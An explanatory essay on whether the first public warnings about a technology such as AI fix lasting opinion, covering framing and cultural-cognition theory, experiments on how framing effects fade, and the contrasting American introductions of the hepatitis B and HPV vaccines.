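# How the first warnings about AI shape lasting public opinion, compared with vaccines, nanotechnology and geoengineering

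## What a first frame is, and what would show that it lasts

Most people hear about the dangers of a new technology before they have used it or seen it at work. They form their early impressions from whatever reaches them from the few scientists, companies, officials or campaigners who speak first. Public opinion researchers disagree about whether the first description of a danger shapes opinion for years or whether later events and signals from political parties soon outweigh it. Since 2014, scientists and company leaders have warned the public about artificial intelligence (AI), citing dangers that range from lost jobs to human extinction. AI can be compared with two vaccines, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) and solar geoengineering (reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth), which have longer histories.

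### Five terms and a gas stove

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some considerations stand out over others. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a widely used definition in 1993, reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*. For Entman, framing an issue means selecting parts of it and making them prominent to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. The messenger is the person or body the audience sees as the source of a message. The venue is where the message appears, such as a journal, a legislature or a television programme. A person's first exposure is the first message about a technology's danger that they take in. Cultural coding has occurred when a view on a risk has come to mark people as members of a political or cultural group.

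An American row over gas stoves in January 2023 had all five. At the start of that month, the stoves' health and climate effects were a subject for policymakers and academics, according to *Gas stoves became part of the culture war* (GBH, 2023). On 9 January, Bloomberg News published an interview with Richard Trumka Jr., a member of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, who raised the prospect of stricter rules on new stoves because of indoor air pollution. Trumka was the messenger, a news interview was the venue, and the frame was a household health hazard for a regulator to address. Republican politicians replied with another frame, in which the government was intruding into people's kitchens. Congressman Jim Jordan tweeted "God. Guns. Gas Stoves", and the political organisation of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, sold aprons modelled on a yellow flag that the conservative Tea Party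 movement had adopted. Within two days, the commission's chair said the agency had no plans for a ban (Natter, 2023, *Your gas stove is safe*).

Someone who had never thought about stove fumes might have first heard about them through Trumka's interview or through Jordan's tweet. A person's first exposure can therefore differ from the first message on the public record, and can frame the subject in the opposite way. The aprons were an attempt at cultural coding, but there is reason to doubt that it had taken hold among voters. The Climate Advocacy Lab's summary of polls from the period cites one by the firm Navigator in which voters of every affiliation said they liked both gas and electric stoves. Opinion on the policy did not divide strictly by party either. Martinez (2023), in *Amid the GOP's Gas Stove Crusade*, reported a survey of 2,125 adults taken nine days after the interview, in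 which 26% of Democrats opposed a ban on natural gas in new buildings in their own communities.

### How a risk comes to belong to a group

Cultural cognition is the theory that people judge risks in ways that fit their group's values. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues developed it from an older idea of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* starts from the premise that calling a practice dangerous invites restrictions on it and blame for the people who engage in it. A group therefore gains when its rivals' practices look harmful and loses when its own do, and Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people come to notice dangers in ways that serve their group.

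To test this, Kahan's team built two scales to measure people's values. One runs from hierarchy, the view that offices, duties and entitlements should follow rank and social role, to equality. A typical item is the statement that the women's rights movement has gone too far. The other runs from individualism, the view that people should fend for themselves, to community, the view that society should secure everyone's basic needs. Respondents mark how far they agree with each item, which gives them a score on each scale and a position on a map with four quadrants. The Cultural Cognition Project (2011), Kahan's research group, treats the scales as cross-cutting, so a person's place on one does not determine their place on the other. Earlier researchers had used a separate scale for each worldview, so a person could score high on both hierarchy and equality, and the theory then gave no definite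 prediction about that person. American respondents answer related items on the newer scales consistently (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, is 0.76 and 0.84 for the six-item versions), but respondents in other countries do so less consistently.

The theory's standard prediction is that hierarchical individualists will play down environmental and technological risks, because taking them seriously would lead to limits on commerce and reflect badly on the people in charge. It also predicts that egalitarian communitarians, who see industry as a source of unjust inequality, will take the same risks seriously.

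Values alone do not explain why some risks divide people and most do not. Kahan's *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance* starts from the fact that nobody can check more than a small part of the science they rely on. People manage by recognising who knows what, and their best guide is how others like them behave. A man who sees his best friend and his brother-in-law eat genetically modified corn chips without worrying needs no further reassurance that the chips are safe. This works because every large group contains people who understand science and pass on what they know, but it fails when groups are in conflict and people's answers to a factual question come to show which side they are on.

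At that point the individual's incentives change. Let *q* be the chance that one person's opinion alters the outcome, *L* the loss if the outcome is bad, and *S* the harm to that person from falling out with friends, relatives and colleagues. A person does better by siding with the group whenever *S* is greater than *q* times *L*. For a patient choosing a treatment, *q* is close to one and *L* is large. For a citizen forming a view on global warming, *q* is practically zero, because one person's belief will not change the climate or the law, while *S* may be considerable. Holding the group's view is then sensible for each person, even if the group is wrong and everyone ends up worse off.

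Kahan's team looked for this in how people recognise experts. *Cultural Cognition and Risk Communication*, a set of slides by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, describes how they showed 1,500 Americans a fictional meteorologist with a post at MIT, a Harvard doctorate and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some read a statement in which he called human-caused warming beyond reasonable dispute, and others read one in which he called that conclusion premature. Among hierarchical individualists, 27% were likely to accept him as a trustworthy expert when he warned of warming, compared with more than 80% when he doubted it. The corresponding figures for egalitarian communitarians were more than 80% and 45%. The groups also differed on whether most experts agree that humans are warming the planet, with 72% of egalitarian communitarians saying yes, against 16% of hierarchical individualists.

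### Can people divide while reasoning well?

The main objection to all this is that people who care only about the truth could behave in the same way. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief, multiplies a person's prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Anna and Ben each give a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that some technology is dangerous, and both hear a scientist warn about it. Anna trusts scientists and thinks the warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds become even, or 50%. Ben believes that scientists like this one issue warnings whatever the facts, so his ratio is 1 and he stays at 20%. If he also suspects that the scientist is working against people like him, he may treat the warning as evidence against the danger, and a ratio of one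 half would bring him down to about 11%. Neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic, and they reach different conclusions because they already differed in how much they trusted the scientist.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the evidence on climate opinion fits this account as well as it fits Kahan's. Source credibility, they point out, depends on how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a messenger is. When people reject a report from a scientific academy, a researcher cannot tell whether they are protecting their identity or doubt the academy. The experiment with the fictional meteorologist has the same weakness, because someone already confident that humans are warming the planet has a reason other than protecting their identity to think less of an expert who denies it. Tappin, Pennycook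 and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, extend the criticism to the two standard designs in the field. One design switches a study's conclusion, and the other switches the party that endorses a piece of information. They argue that either switch changes other things that affect reasoning along with the political motive.

Kahan replies that loyalty to a group differs from attachment to one's existing beliefs, and that the difference can be observed. In an essay on measuring motivated reasoning, he concedes that many experiments prove nothing, because people who don't change their minds may have strong priors or may have already heard the arguments. But on a new issue, he argues, people have no meaningful beliefs to defend, so if they still divide along cultural lines, group values must be determining how much weight they give the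 evidence. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* proposes an experimental design to separate the two processes. This answers only part of the objection. People with no view on a new technology still have views on scientists, regulators and big business, and those views could divide them when they first hear of it, without any influence from friends.

Evidence is mixed on whether people who are better with numbers or think more analytically are less biased about politics. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, people read a table of results that was easy to misinterpret. The most numerate did best when the table described a skin-rash treatment. When the same figures described a gun ban, answers split by politics, and the split was widest among the most numerate, as one would expect if people use their abilities to support their own side. But *Bayesian or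 biased?* compared people's revised political beliefs with an unbiased benchmark and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to it.

A newer design avoids part of this difficulty. If people update by Bayes' rule, the order in which they receive information should not affect their final belief. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this to look for bias. They gave Americans real party endorsements of ballot propositions, either before or after reasons for and against. An endorsement from the participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, but it had no greater effect when it came first. In a second experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more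 likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for it. When they learned their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Order mattered when people had to argue a side, which suggests looking for lasting first frames among activists and politicians before looking in the general public, though order within a survey is very different from order over years.

### Three rival accounts

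The literature contains three explanations of lasting opinion about a technology. In the first-message account, the frame, messenger and venue of the earliest warnings fix how people see the danger. In the party-cue account, people follow current events and party cues, which are signals from a party or its leaders about which position its supporters hold. In the prior-values account, people's values determine their opinions, whatever anyone tells them. In some situations, the three accounts predict different opinions.

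| Account | Two similar publics hear different first messages | Party leaders later change position | A new risk, before any party takes a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | Their opinions still differ years later | Opinion moves little | The earliest frame sets the pattern |
| Party cues and events | The difference fades | Supporters follow | Little division |
| Prior values | Both divide along the same lines | Opinion moves little | Division on first hearing, by values |

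The first-message account needs the most evidence. The order of messages makes no difference to an ideal reasoner, so a first frame can last only if people remember it better, commit themselves to it in public, or find that their group has adopted it. These mechanisms matter because framing effects tend to fade in experiments. The endorsement results of Little and Nunnari support the party-cue account, and Druckman and McGrath note that the public's division over climate change mirrors the division among party elites. They also describe an experiment on an American energy law in which people backed the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. The effect vanished among participants who had to justify their position, so party cues too have less influence when people expect to give reasons.

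In Kahan's later work, values supply the lines along which a public can split over a risk, but whether it splits depends partly on how the risk enters public life, which can be a matter of chance. His theory is sometimes taken to explain opinion by prior values alone, and Douglas and Wildavsky's version comes close to that, with each way of life having its own typical set of feared dangers. Fixed values cannot explain why American states accepted the hepatitis B vaccine for schoolchildren far more readily than the HPV vaccine, since both protect against sexually transmitted viruses.

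### Four tests

Four questions can help to tell the accounts apart in a real case.

1. Did division follow the first messages? This takes measurements of opinion from before and after. If groups already disagreed when the warnings began, the warnings did not create the disagreement. If they agreed for years afterwards and split only when party leaders spoke, the leaders are the better suspects.

2. Is there a comparable technology, or a comparable country, with a different introduction? Kahan offers genetically modified food. Campaigners in the United States spent two decades warning about it, and fewer than half of Americans realised that it was on sale, while similar spending in Europe produced widespread anxiety and kept the products out of shops. Covid-19 gives another comparison. Pennycook et al., in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, treat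 it as a sort of natural experiment, since culturally similar countries faced the same crisis but only the United States politicised it to an extreme degree.

3. Did the division outlast the messages? A split that continues while politicians repeat the original slogans is just what the party-cue account predicts. The informative periods are those in which the first messengers have fallen silent or the parties have changed their positions.

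4. What else could explain it? Candidates include an accident, a new law, a price rise, a change in who owns or sells the technology, and growing hostility between the parties on every subject at once.

A single case cannot show what caused a division in public opinion, however complete the record. If a first message caused the division, it would have been smaller or absent had someone else spoken first or spoken differently, and nobody can observe that alternative. In the gas stove dispute, Trumka's interview, the Republican replies and the commission's denial all came within days, and the public already disagreed about regulation, so an advocate of any of the three accounts could explain the events convincingly.

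Studying only famous controversies makes this worse. Kahan calls the mistake "ignoring the denominator". A scholar who studies climate change and gun control will find clumsy scientists, misinformation and frightened citizens, and may blame them for the conflict without noticing that uncontroversial subjects have them too. He reports a 2014 survey of 1,800 Americans in which the correlation between conservative politics and perceived risk was −0.65 for global warming, −0.55 for private gun ownership and −0.50 for fracking. For the six other risks he shows, including food colourings, power lines and nanotechnology, it was between −0.11 and 0.04. An explanation of why the first three risks divided people politically also has to explain why the other six did not. Paired cases help with that, but they are never perfectly matched. American and European shoppers also had different regulators, farm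 lobbies and food scares, so comparing them rules out some possible causes but leaves several others.

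## Experiments on how long a first message lasts

Experiments can show on a small scale how opinion changes when a different message comes first, because researchers randomly assign which message people hear and when, then measure their opinions again later. In most of these experiments, the effect of a single message shrinks within days or weeks, and when two opposing messages arrive some time apart, the later one has more influence. These results count against the first-message account, although some experiments have found conditions in which the first message keeps its influence.

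### Opposing frames, weeks apart

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published two experiments on the order of frames in 2010, one about the Patriot Act, an American counter-terrorism law, and the other about limits on urban sprawl. Participants read a frame for or against the policy and then, days or weeks later, another frame, often the opposing one. Some people first read that limiting sprawl would preserve open space, and later that it would raise housing costs. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) reports that the first frame usually faded and the second took over, so people who had first read about open space came to oppose the limits. The pattern was weaker for the Patriot Act. Strong frames from both sides tend to cancel out when people read them in one sitting, so the gap in time gives the later frame its advantage.

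Unlike the others, participants who formed a strong opinion on reading the first frame mostly kept it after reading the second. Psychologists explain the difference by two ways of forming an opinion. Some people keep a running judgement and adjust it with each message, so it can survive after they have forgotten the messages. Others form an opinion only when asked, using whatever they can remember, which is often the last thing they heard. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) argue in *How Quickly We Forget* that relying on memory is more common, because few citizens think carefully about the political messages that reach them.

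The evidence for running judgements depends on how researchers space the messages. In a 1996 study by Milton Lodge and colleagues, which Hill and colleagues describe, people read a list of invented candidates' positions all at once and rated the candidates after a delay. Their ratings matched the full list, including the positions they could no longer recall, so they must have formed a judgement while reading. When Mitchell repeated the procedure in 2012 over several weeks, with one new position a week, participants still kept a running judgement but didn't use it, and each week's rating followed the newest position.

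In an internet experiment on urban growth, Chong and Druckman also found that most of the change in opinion had disappeared after 21 days, except among the few people who scored highest on a test of how readily they think through arguments. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, they likewise report that people motivated to form strong opinions from the first frames tend to defend them against later ones. These findings, like Little and Nunnari's, suggest that a first warning is more likely to last among people with a reason to think about it than among those who glanced at a headline.

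### How fast an effect fades

Researchers often describe how fast an effect fades by its half-life, the time the effect takes to shrink by half. If *E* is the effect at the start and *h* is the half-life, the effect left after time *t* is *E* × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

If a hypothetical warning raised the share of people who call a technology dangerous by 8 percentage points, and this effect had a half-life of one week, it would fall to 4 points after one week, 2 after two, 1 after three and 0.5 after four. If 2 of the original 8 points never faded, because a minority of the audience had formed a running judgement, only the other 6 would shrink. The effect after *t* weeks would then be 2 + 6 × (1/2)^*t* points.

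| Weeks after the warning | Everything fades | 2 points last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 2.02 |
| 52 | 0 | 2 |

In the first week or two the curves are so close that a researcher who stopped there could easily mistake one for the other. By the eighth week they have clearly separated, but only by 2 points. If opinion divides about evenly, a study needs nearly 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Many experiments have a few dozen per group, so a finding that an effect has vanished can rule out a large remaining effect but usually not a small one. The formula also assumes that effects only shrink, whereas in the sleeper effect a message gains influence as people forget that they distrusted its source.

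The best-known measurement of how quickly a message's effect fades comes from Texas Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign. That January, the campaign let researchers randomly choose when its television advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how heavily they would run. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) calls this the first large-scale experiment on paid political advertising, with about $2 million of television and radio time. Interviewers telephoned voters in each market every day and asked about the candidates without mentioning the advertisements. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the television advertisements ran, but one week's advertising changed the following week's opinion by only −0.17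 points. The radio advertisements had no significant effect.

The main television advertisement showed sweeping landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry spoke about being proud of Texas. It gave viewers little to reason about, and few of them had a decision to make yet because the general election was ten months away. A warning that a product causes cancer might last longer, so applying the Texas rate of decay to technology risks would require other evidence.

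Hill and colleagues estimated decay over a longer period by linking records of advertising in each media market to surveys of voters. In the 2000 presidential election the half-life was about four days, though a small part of the effect remained after six weeks. In the 2006 elections for governor, the Senate and the House, advertisements had larger immediate effects, but the half-life was only one to two days and there was no detectable lasting effect. The two studies agree fairly well. After a week, about 30% of an effect remains if the half-life is four days, 9% if it is two days and less than 1% if it is one day, so little of the effect of a governor's campaign like Perry's should have remained a week later. However, Hill and colleagues did not control where the advertisements ran, and campaigns choose their markets for reasons that may also affect opinion.

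About half of the advertising effect still present on Election Day in 2000 came from the last week's advertisements. Small effects remaining from the five weeks before added up to the rest. County voting returns showed a similar pattern, which means that even short-lived changes of opinion altered votes when they came close enough to the election.

Newspaper opinion articles have had longer-lasting effects than advertisements. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested five articles in two randomised panel experiments, which question the same people repeatedly. Readers' views on the issue that the article discussed shifted by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted for at least a month. Their views on other issues hardly changed. The theory of running judgements roughly predicts this difference from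 television spots, because an opinion article sets out reasons and a person who reads it through has probably formed a judgement by the end. Political messages therefore have no single half-life, and where a first warning appears may affect how long its effect lasts as well as who sees it.

Laboratory psychologists in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that most effects fade, with opinion usually slipping back within days or weeks. To make the change last, they repeated the message, delivered it in a "gruff and stern" voice, had people write out their reactions, or told them that their peers had found it convincing. These methods often worked, but Hill and colleagues take the effort they required as a sign of how hard it is to produce lasting change in ordinary conditions.

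### Choosing what to read next

In most of these experiments, participants read nothing relevant between the first message and the last. Outside a laboratory, someone who has just heard that a technology is dangerous can look it up. Druckman, Fein and Leeper designed their 2012 experiment to see what difference being able to look up information makes.

They recruited 547 people, a mix of students at Northwestern University and older adults living nearby, for four sessions a week apart between November 2010 and February 2011. The subject was whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone. The frame in favour stressed inequalities in care, and the frame against stressed costs. A separate group of 54 people had judged the two frames about equally effective. In the first session most participants read two articles with one of the frames, and in the fourth they read two with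 the other. In the second and third sessions, some people read only articles on unrelated subjects, such as 3-D films. Others read four more articles per session that repeated their first frame. A third group had 15 minutes with a page of 35 headlines and could open as many articles as they liked. Four of the 35 articles used the participant's first frame, four used the opposing one, and the rest covered other arguments or other subjects.

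The table shows average support for universal government insurance, on a seven-point scale, in the first and fourth sessions. Among people who read nothing about health care at any point, support barely changed, from 4.90 to 4.95.

| Second and third sessions | Inequality frame first, costs last | Costs frame first, inequality last |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles only | 5.43, then 4.47 | 3.75, then 5.35 |
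| First frame repeated | 5.63, then 5.40 | 3.50, then 3.82 |
| Free choice of articles | 5.56, then 5.19 | 3.74, then 3.95 |

People who read only unrelated articles between the first and fourth sessions changed sides after reading the opposing case, as participants had in 2010. The gap between those who had started with inequality and those who had started with costs went from 1.68 points in the first session to 0.88 in the opposite direction in the fourth. Among people who could choose their articles, most of the first frame's effect remained after they read the opposing case, and the gap fell from 1.82 points to 1.24.

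Their choice of articles helps to explain why. In each session, people who had first read about inequality opened on average about one more article with that frame than with the costs frame, while people who had first read about costs opened 0.7 to 0.8 more articles with the costs frame. Those who had started with both frames, or with neither, chose evenly between the two. By the end, people who had started with one frame and chosen their own reading were more certain of their opinions than the comparison group and rated the opposing articles as less effective. They were also less likely to leave an email address for further information about health plans.

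Only one of the two free-choice groups, the one that began with costs, ended up clearly apart from people who had read nothing. The group that began with inequality finished at 5.19, not significantly above the comparison group's 4.95. Participants also chose which articles to open, so those who were going to keep their first opinion anyway may have been the ones who looked for agreeable articles. Of the older adults, 68% were Democrats, and the issue had divided the parties for two years. However, a sample like that might be expected to resist the costs frame, and it did not.

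Druckman and colleagues also ran a small study that lasted much longer. In May 2010, 48 eligible voters in an Illinois congressional district saw a mock-up of the campaign website of either the Democrat, Jan Schakowsky, or the Republican, Joel Pollak. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers favoured Schakowsky, those who saw her site averaged 5.44 and those who saw his averaged 4.08. Five months later, 68% of the people who had seen Pollak's site said they had since looked for information about him, compared with 9% of those who had seen Schakowsky's. For information about Schakowsky, the figures were 57% of those who had seen her site and 24% of those who had seen his. Preferences changed by an average of 0.87 points among voters who had looked up the candidate whose site they saw, and by 1.5 points among those who had not. The researchers assigned the websites at random, so they can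 conclude that the site people saw affected their later searching. It is less certain that the searching kept opinions steady, because people chose for themselves whether to search.

People also cared about health care. In national polls during the experiment, almost 10% of Americans named it as the country's most important problem. Druckman and colleagues suspect that they would have found something different on a less prominent issue, because people with weak opinions look for less information and choose it more evenly. A 2009 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Hart and colleagues found that people favour information that matches their views more on political issues than on any other kind. Selective reading may therefore be too weak to preserve a first frame for a technology that few have heard of and no party has taken up. It should grow stronger if the technology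 becomes a political issue, but by then the first frame may have faded.

Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied technologies of that kind in 2011, in experiments on genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes (extremely thin tubes of carbon). Facts influenced people's first opinions no more than background factors such as their values did, and adding a fact to an argument made it little more persuasive. Once people had a clear first opinion, they interpreted new factual information in a way that favoured it. This bias affected how people judged what they read, so it can protect a first opinion even when they have no choice over their reading. But it depends on their having formed a clear opinion, and many people who hear a first warning never do.

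### Hearing the same thing again

Repetition preserved the effect of the first frame slightly better than free choice did. In the groups that kept reading the same side, a gap of 2.13 points in the first session was still 1.58 in the fourth. The evidence is also cleaner, because the researchers decided who read the repeated frame and how often. Druckman and colleagues think repetition works by making people more certain, because they come to trust what they have heard several times and so resist the other side. Certainty rose in these groups, but it rose just as much among people who had read both sides repeatedly and whose opinions had barely changed.

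Repetition can also make a fading effect look permanent. Suppose the hypothetical warning above, with its half-life of one week and no lasting remainder, is repeated every Monday and restores the full 8 points each time. The effect then moves between 8 and 4 points while the warnings continue. Weekly polls would show a stable change in opinion even though no single warning had a lasting effect, and four weeks after the last warning the effect would be down to half a point. Hill and colleagues think much of political life works like this, with party conflict, wartime propaganda and similar continuous messages holding opinions in place, while the effects of one-off messages tend to disappear. Their examples of one-off messages are the Texas advertisements and a single government report on the finances of Social Security, the American state pension system, neither of which had a lasting effect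 on opinion.

If people who heard a warning go on to read mostly warnings, the first message's effect continues without the messenger. If an opinion lasts only while somebody keeps repeating the message, the first messenger matters less than whoever repeats it, which may well be a political party. Polls can show the same opinions in both cases while the repetition continues, and the 2012 experiment followed people for only a week after the repetition ended.

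### From weeks to years

All of these experiments were much shorter than the years over which opinion about a technology develops. The health care study took three weeks, the study of opinion articles followed participants for about a month, and the analysis of presidential advertising covered six weeks. The longest interval, five months, was in the study of 48 Illinois voters. The health care study also measured final opinions in the same session as the last two articles, so it shows that a recent message can outweigh an older one on the day it arrives, but not whether the recent message would have faded a week later.

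Extending the curves past the end of the study doesn't help much. Suppose the 2-point remainder in the worked example is fading with a half-life of six months. After six weeks it would be 1.7 points, which an ordinary survey couldn't distinguish from 2. It would be 0.5 points after a year and almost nothing after five. A six-week study therefore can't tell a permanent effect from one that disappears within a couple of years, and the first-message account depends on that difference.

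Participants in the health care experiment had lived through two years of argument about reform, so for most of them the first frame they saw in the study can't have been their first exposure to the issue. When Druckman and colleagues analysed 387 *New York Times* articles from February 2009 to March 2010, they found the costs frame in 73% of them and the inequality frame in 6%. People are less likely to have already heard arguments about a new technology, which makes the nanotube experiments valuable, but those too followed people only briefly.

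Finally, most of these experiments gave different messages to people who went on living in the same country. If an early warning leads a legislature to pass a law, or a party to adopt a position that its leaders repeat for ten years, everyone in the study lives with the result, whichever article they read. Comparing the groups would show no difference, even if the warning had changed opinion across the whole country.

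## Hepatitis B and HPV vaccines: two introductions compared

The experiments could not show how a technology's introduction can affect laws and politicians' positions as well as individual opinions, but the history of two American vaccines gives some evidence. Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, of the liver and the cervix respectively. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a hepatitis B vaccine for all babies in 1991 and an HPV vaccine for girls aged 11 or 12 in 2006. Most states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little argument. The HPV vaccine set off fights in legislatures across the country, and three years later only Virginia and the District of Columbia required it.

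### How parents first heard

State health administrators added the hepatitis B vaccine to the list of shots for school through their routine guidelines, without high-profile votes. Most parents learned of it from a paediatrician, according to the Cultural Cognition Project, and most paediatricians advised them to follow the CDC whatever their own politics. Reported infections among adolescents have fallen by 99% since 1991 (Fierce Pharma, *CDC's ACIP votes to change longstanding hepatitis B vaccine guidance for newborns*).

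Merck, the manufacturer of the HPV vaccine Gardasil, wanted to be the established supplier before regulators approved GlaxoSmithKline's rival vaccine, Cervarix. So it applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through a fast-track procedure reserved for treatments of serious diseases. Merck's application was based on cervical cancer, so the first approval covered only girls and women. Merck then paid for a national campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine for school.

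Most people therefore heard of the vaccine through news about a political dispute. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) describes how women's groups lobbied for the requirement and traditional religious groups lobbied against it. Opponents objected that the vaccine did not cover the virus types behind 30% of cervical cancers, that Merck had also made the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx, and that vaccinated girls might feel safe enough to have more unprotected sex.

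In February 2007 the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, ordered that schoolgirls be vaccinated against HPV, making Texas the first state to require it. Because Perry was a conservative Republican, commentators took the order as a sign that opposition on the right might be softening. Then it came out that Merck had contributed to his 2006 re-election campaign. The legislature passed a bill overturning the order, and Perry dropped his promise to veto it. In New Mexico the legislature passed a requirement, but the governor vetoed it.

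### The slower launch that did not happen

Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, argues that the dispute was avoidable. Some people were always going to object to a campaign for laws requiring 11- and 12-year-old girls to have a vaccine against a sexually transmitted disease, but the campaign was unnecessary. In his account, without the fast track, the FDA would have approved both companies' vaccines three years later, for boys and girls together. Private insurance and public programmes would have paid for them from the start, without a law. State administrators could have added them to the school lists later, as they had done with hepatitis B, and parents would have first heard about them in a doctor's office. Kahan and Asheley Landrum made the same comparison at greater length in a 2017 chapter for an Oxford handbook on science communication.

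Kahan does not blame Merck alone. Doctors and medical groups had warned that the launch was likely to cause a row, but he says the FDA and the CDC had no procedure for considering their advice, so nobody there rejected it. He also notes that religious groups had objected to making the vaccine compulsory, not to its approval.

Kahan's article doesn't account for the harm a slower launch would have done. Waiting three years would have left girls without the vaccine's protection against cancer during that time, and some would have caught HPV. Whether waiting would still have saved more lives depends on how much the controversy lowered vaccination, and for how long.

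His evidence on vaccination rates is striking but does not settle that. While legislatures argued about the HPV vaccine, hepatitis B coverage stayed at around 90% of children. By 2012, only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series. But the hepatitis B figure is for small children, who see a doctor often and in most states needed the vaccine for school. The HPV figures are for teenagers, who had to come back for three doses that almost no state required. The boys' figure is a particularly poor guide to the effect of the controversy, since the CDC did not recommend routine vaccination for boys until 2011.

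### What the 2007 experiment tested

Kahan and colleagues ran the experiment behind this argument in April and August 2007, within months of the Texas dispute. The participants were 1,538 American adults drawn at random from a commercial research panel of about 40,000. All had already completed the two values scales, hierarchy against equality and individualism against community. The team expected hierarchical people to see more danger in vaccinating all girls because it seems to condone sex outside traditional norms. They expected individualists to see more danger too, because a requirement intrudes on personal decisions.

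All participants read that some public health experts favoured universal vaccination of girls and others opposed it. One group of 254 then went straight to the questions. A second group of 252 first read one paragraph for the vaccine and one against it, side by side and with no named author. The remaining 1,032 read the same two paragraphs, each under the photograph of a supposed policy expert and a list of his books.

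The team had invented four of these experts, one for each quadrant of the values map, and tested them on other people until the photographs and titles reliably suggested the intended values. One was credited with writing *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another with *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. All four were white men, so that race and sex would not affect the comparison. A computer assigned the experts to the arguments at random, with 12 possible pairings.

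Seven questions measured how far each person thought the risks of vaccination outweighed its benefits, on a scale from 1 to 4. The table gives the scores the team's statistical model predicts for typical members of the two groups expected to differ most.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
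| Both arguments, no named experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Opponent shares the first group's values, supporter shares the second's | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Opponent shares the second group's values, supporter shares the first's | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Reading balanced arguments more than tripled the gap. It widened further when experts argued the side people expected of them, and returned to its size without any arguments when experts argued the unexpected side. The other two groups, hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, followed the same pattern when the arguments came from experts. When the arguments were unsigned, the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

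To measure closeness, the team treated the two values scales as a map. The distance between a participant and an expert is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(*h*² + *i*²), where *h* and *i* are the differences between their hierarchy scores and their individualism scores. The affinity score *A* is the participant's distance from the vaccine's supporter minus the distance from its opponent, so a positive score means that the opponent is closer. With *H* for a participant's hierarchy score and *I* for individualism, the model is

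perceived risk = 1.43 + 0.42*H* + 0.14*I* + 0.19*A*.

For example, imagine a woman who scores 3 on both scales. To her, the opponent seems to hold exactly her values, and the supporter seems to score 2.4 on hierarchy and 2.2 on individualism. The supporter's distance is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so *A* is 1 and her predicted score is 3.30. If the two men swap arguments, *A* becomes −1 and her predicted score drops to 2.92, although the wording of the arguments is the same. However, the whole model explains only 7% of the variation in people's answers, so most of the difference in worry between people came from other factors.

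### Everyone became more worried

Kahan and colleagues concentrate on the gaps between groups, but average concern about the vaccine also rose, from 2.31 among people who read no arguments to 2.81 among those who read both sides. That half-point rise is larger than the 0.41 points by which the arguments widened the gap between the two main groups. Even egalitarian communitarians, who were expected to be receptive to the vaccine, became more worried. When the experts swapped sides, the groups converged on a level of concern that was well above that of people who had read no arguments and at odds with the CDC's position.

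So a public debate could have damaged the vaccine's reputation without dividing people. In a separate experiment from 2010, Sarah Gollust and colleagues found that news of the political conflict over the HPV vaccine weakened support for school mandates. Kahan cites this result as a sign that reports of conflict polarise people, much as the invented experts did. But a loss of support is different from a split, and health officials would have to respond to each differently. They would need trusted doctors to reassure people if the vaccine had a bad reputation with everybody, whereas a split would require them to end the vaccine's association with one side.

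The 2007 experiment also did not test the situation most relevant to the hepatitis B story, in which a family doctor recommends a vaccine and nobody argues. Every participant who saw an expert saw two who disagreed. The Cultural Cognition Project describes the findings as showing that people of all outlooks tend to believe recognised experts, even against their own leanings. The swapped pairings give some support to that, but they do not show how people respond to a single, unopposed expert.

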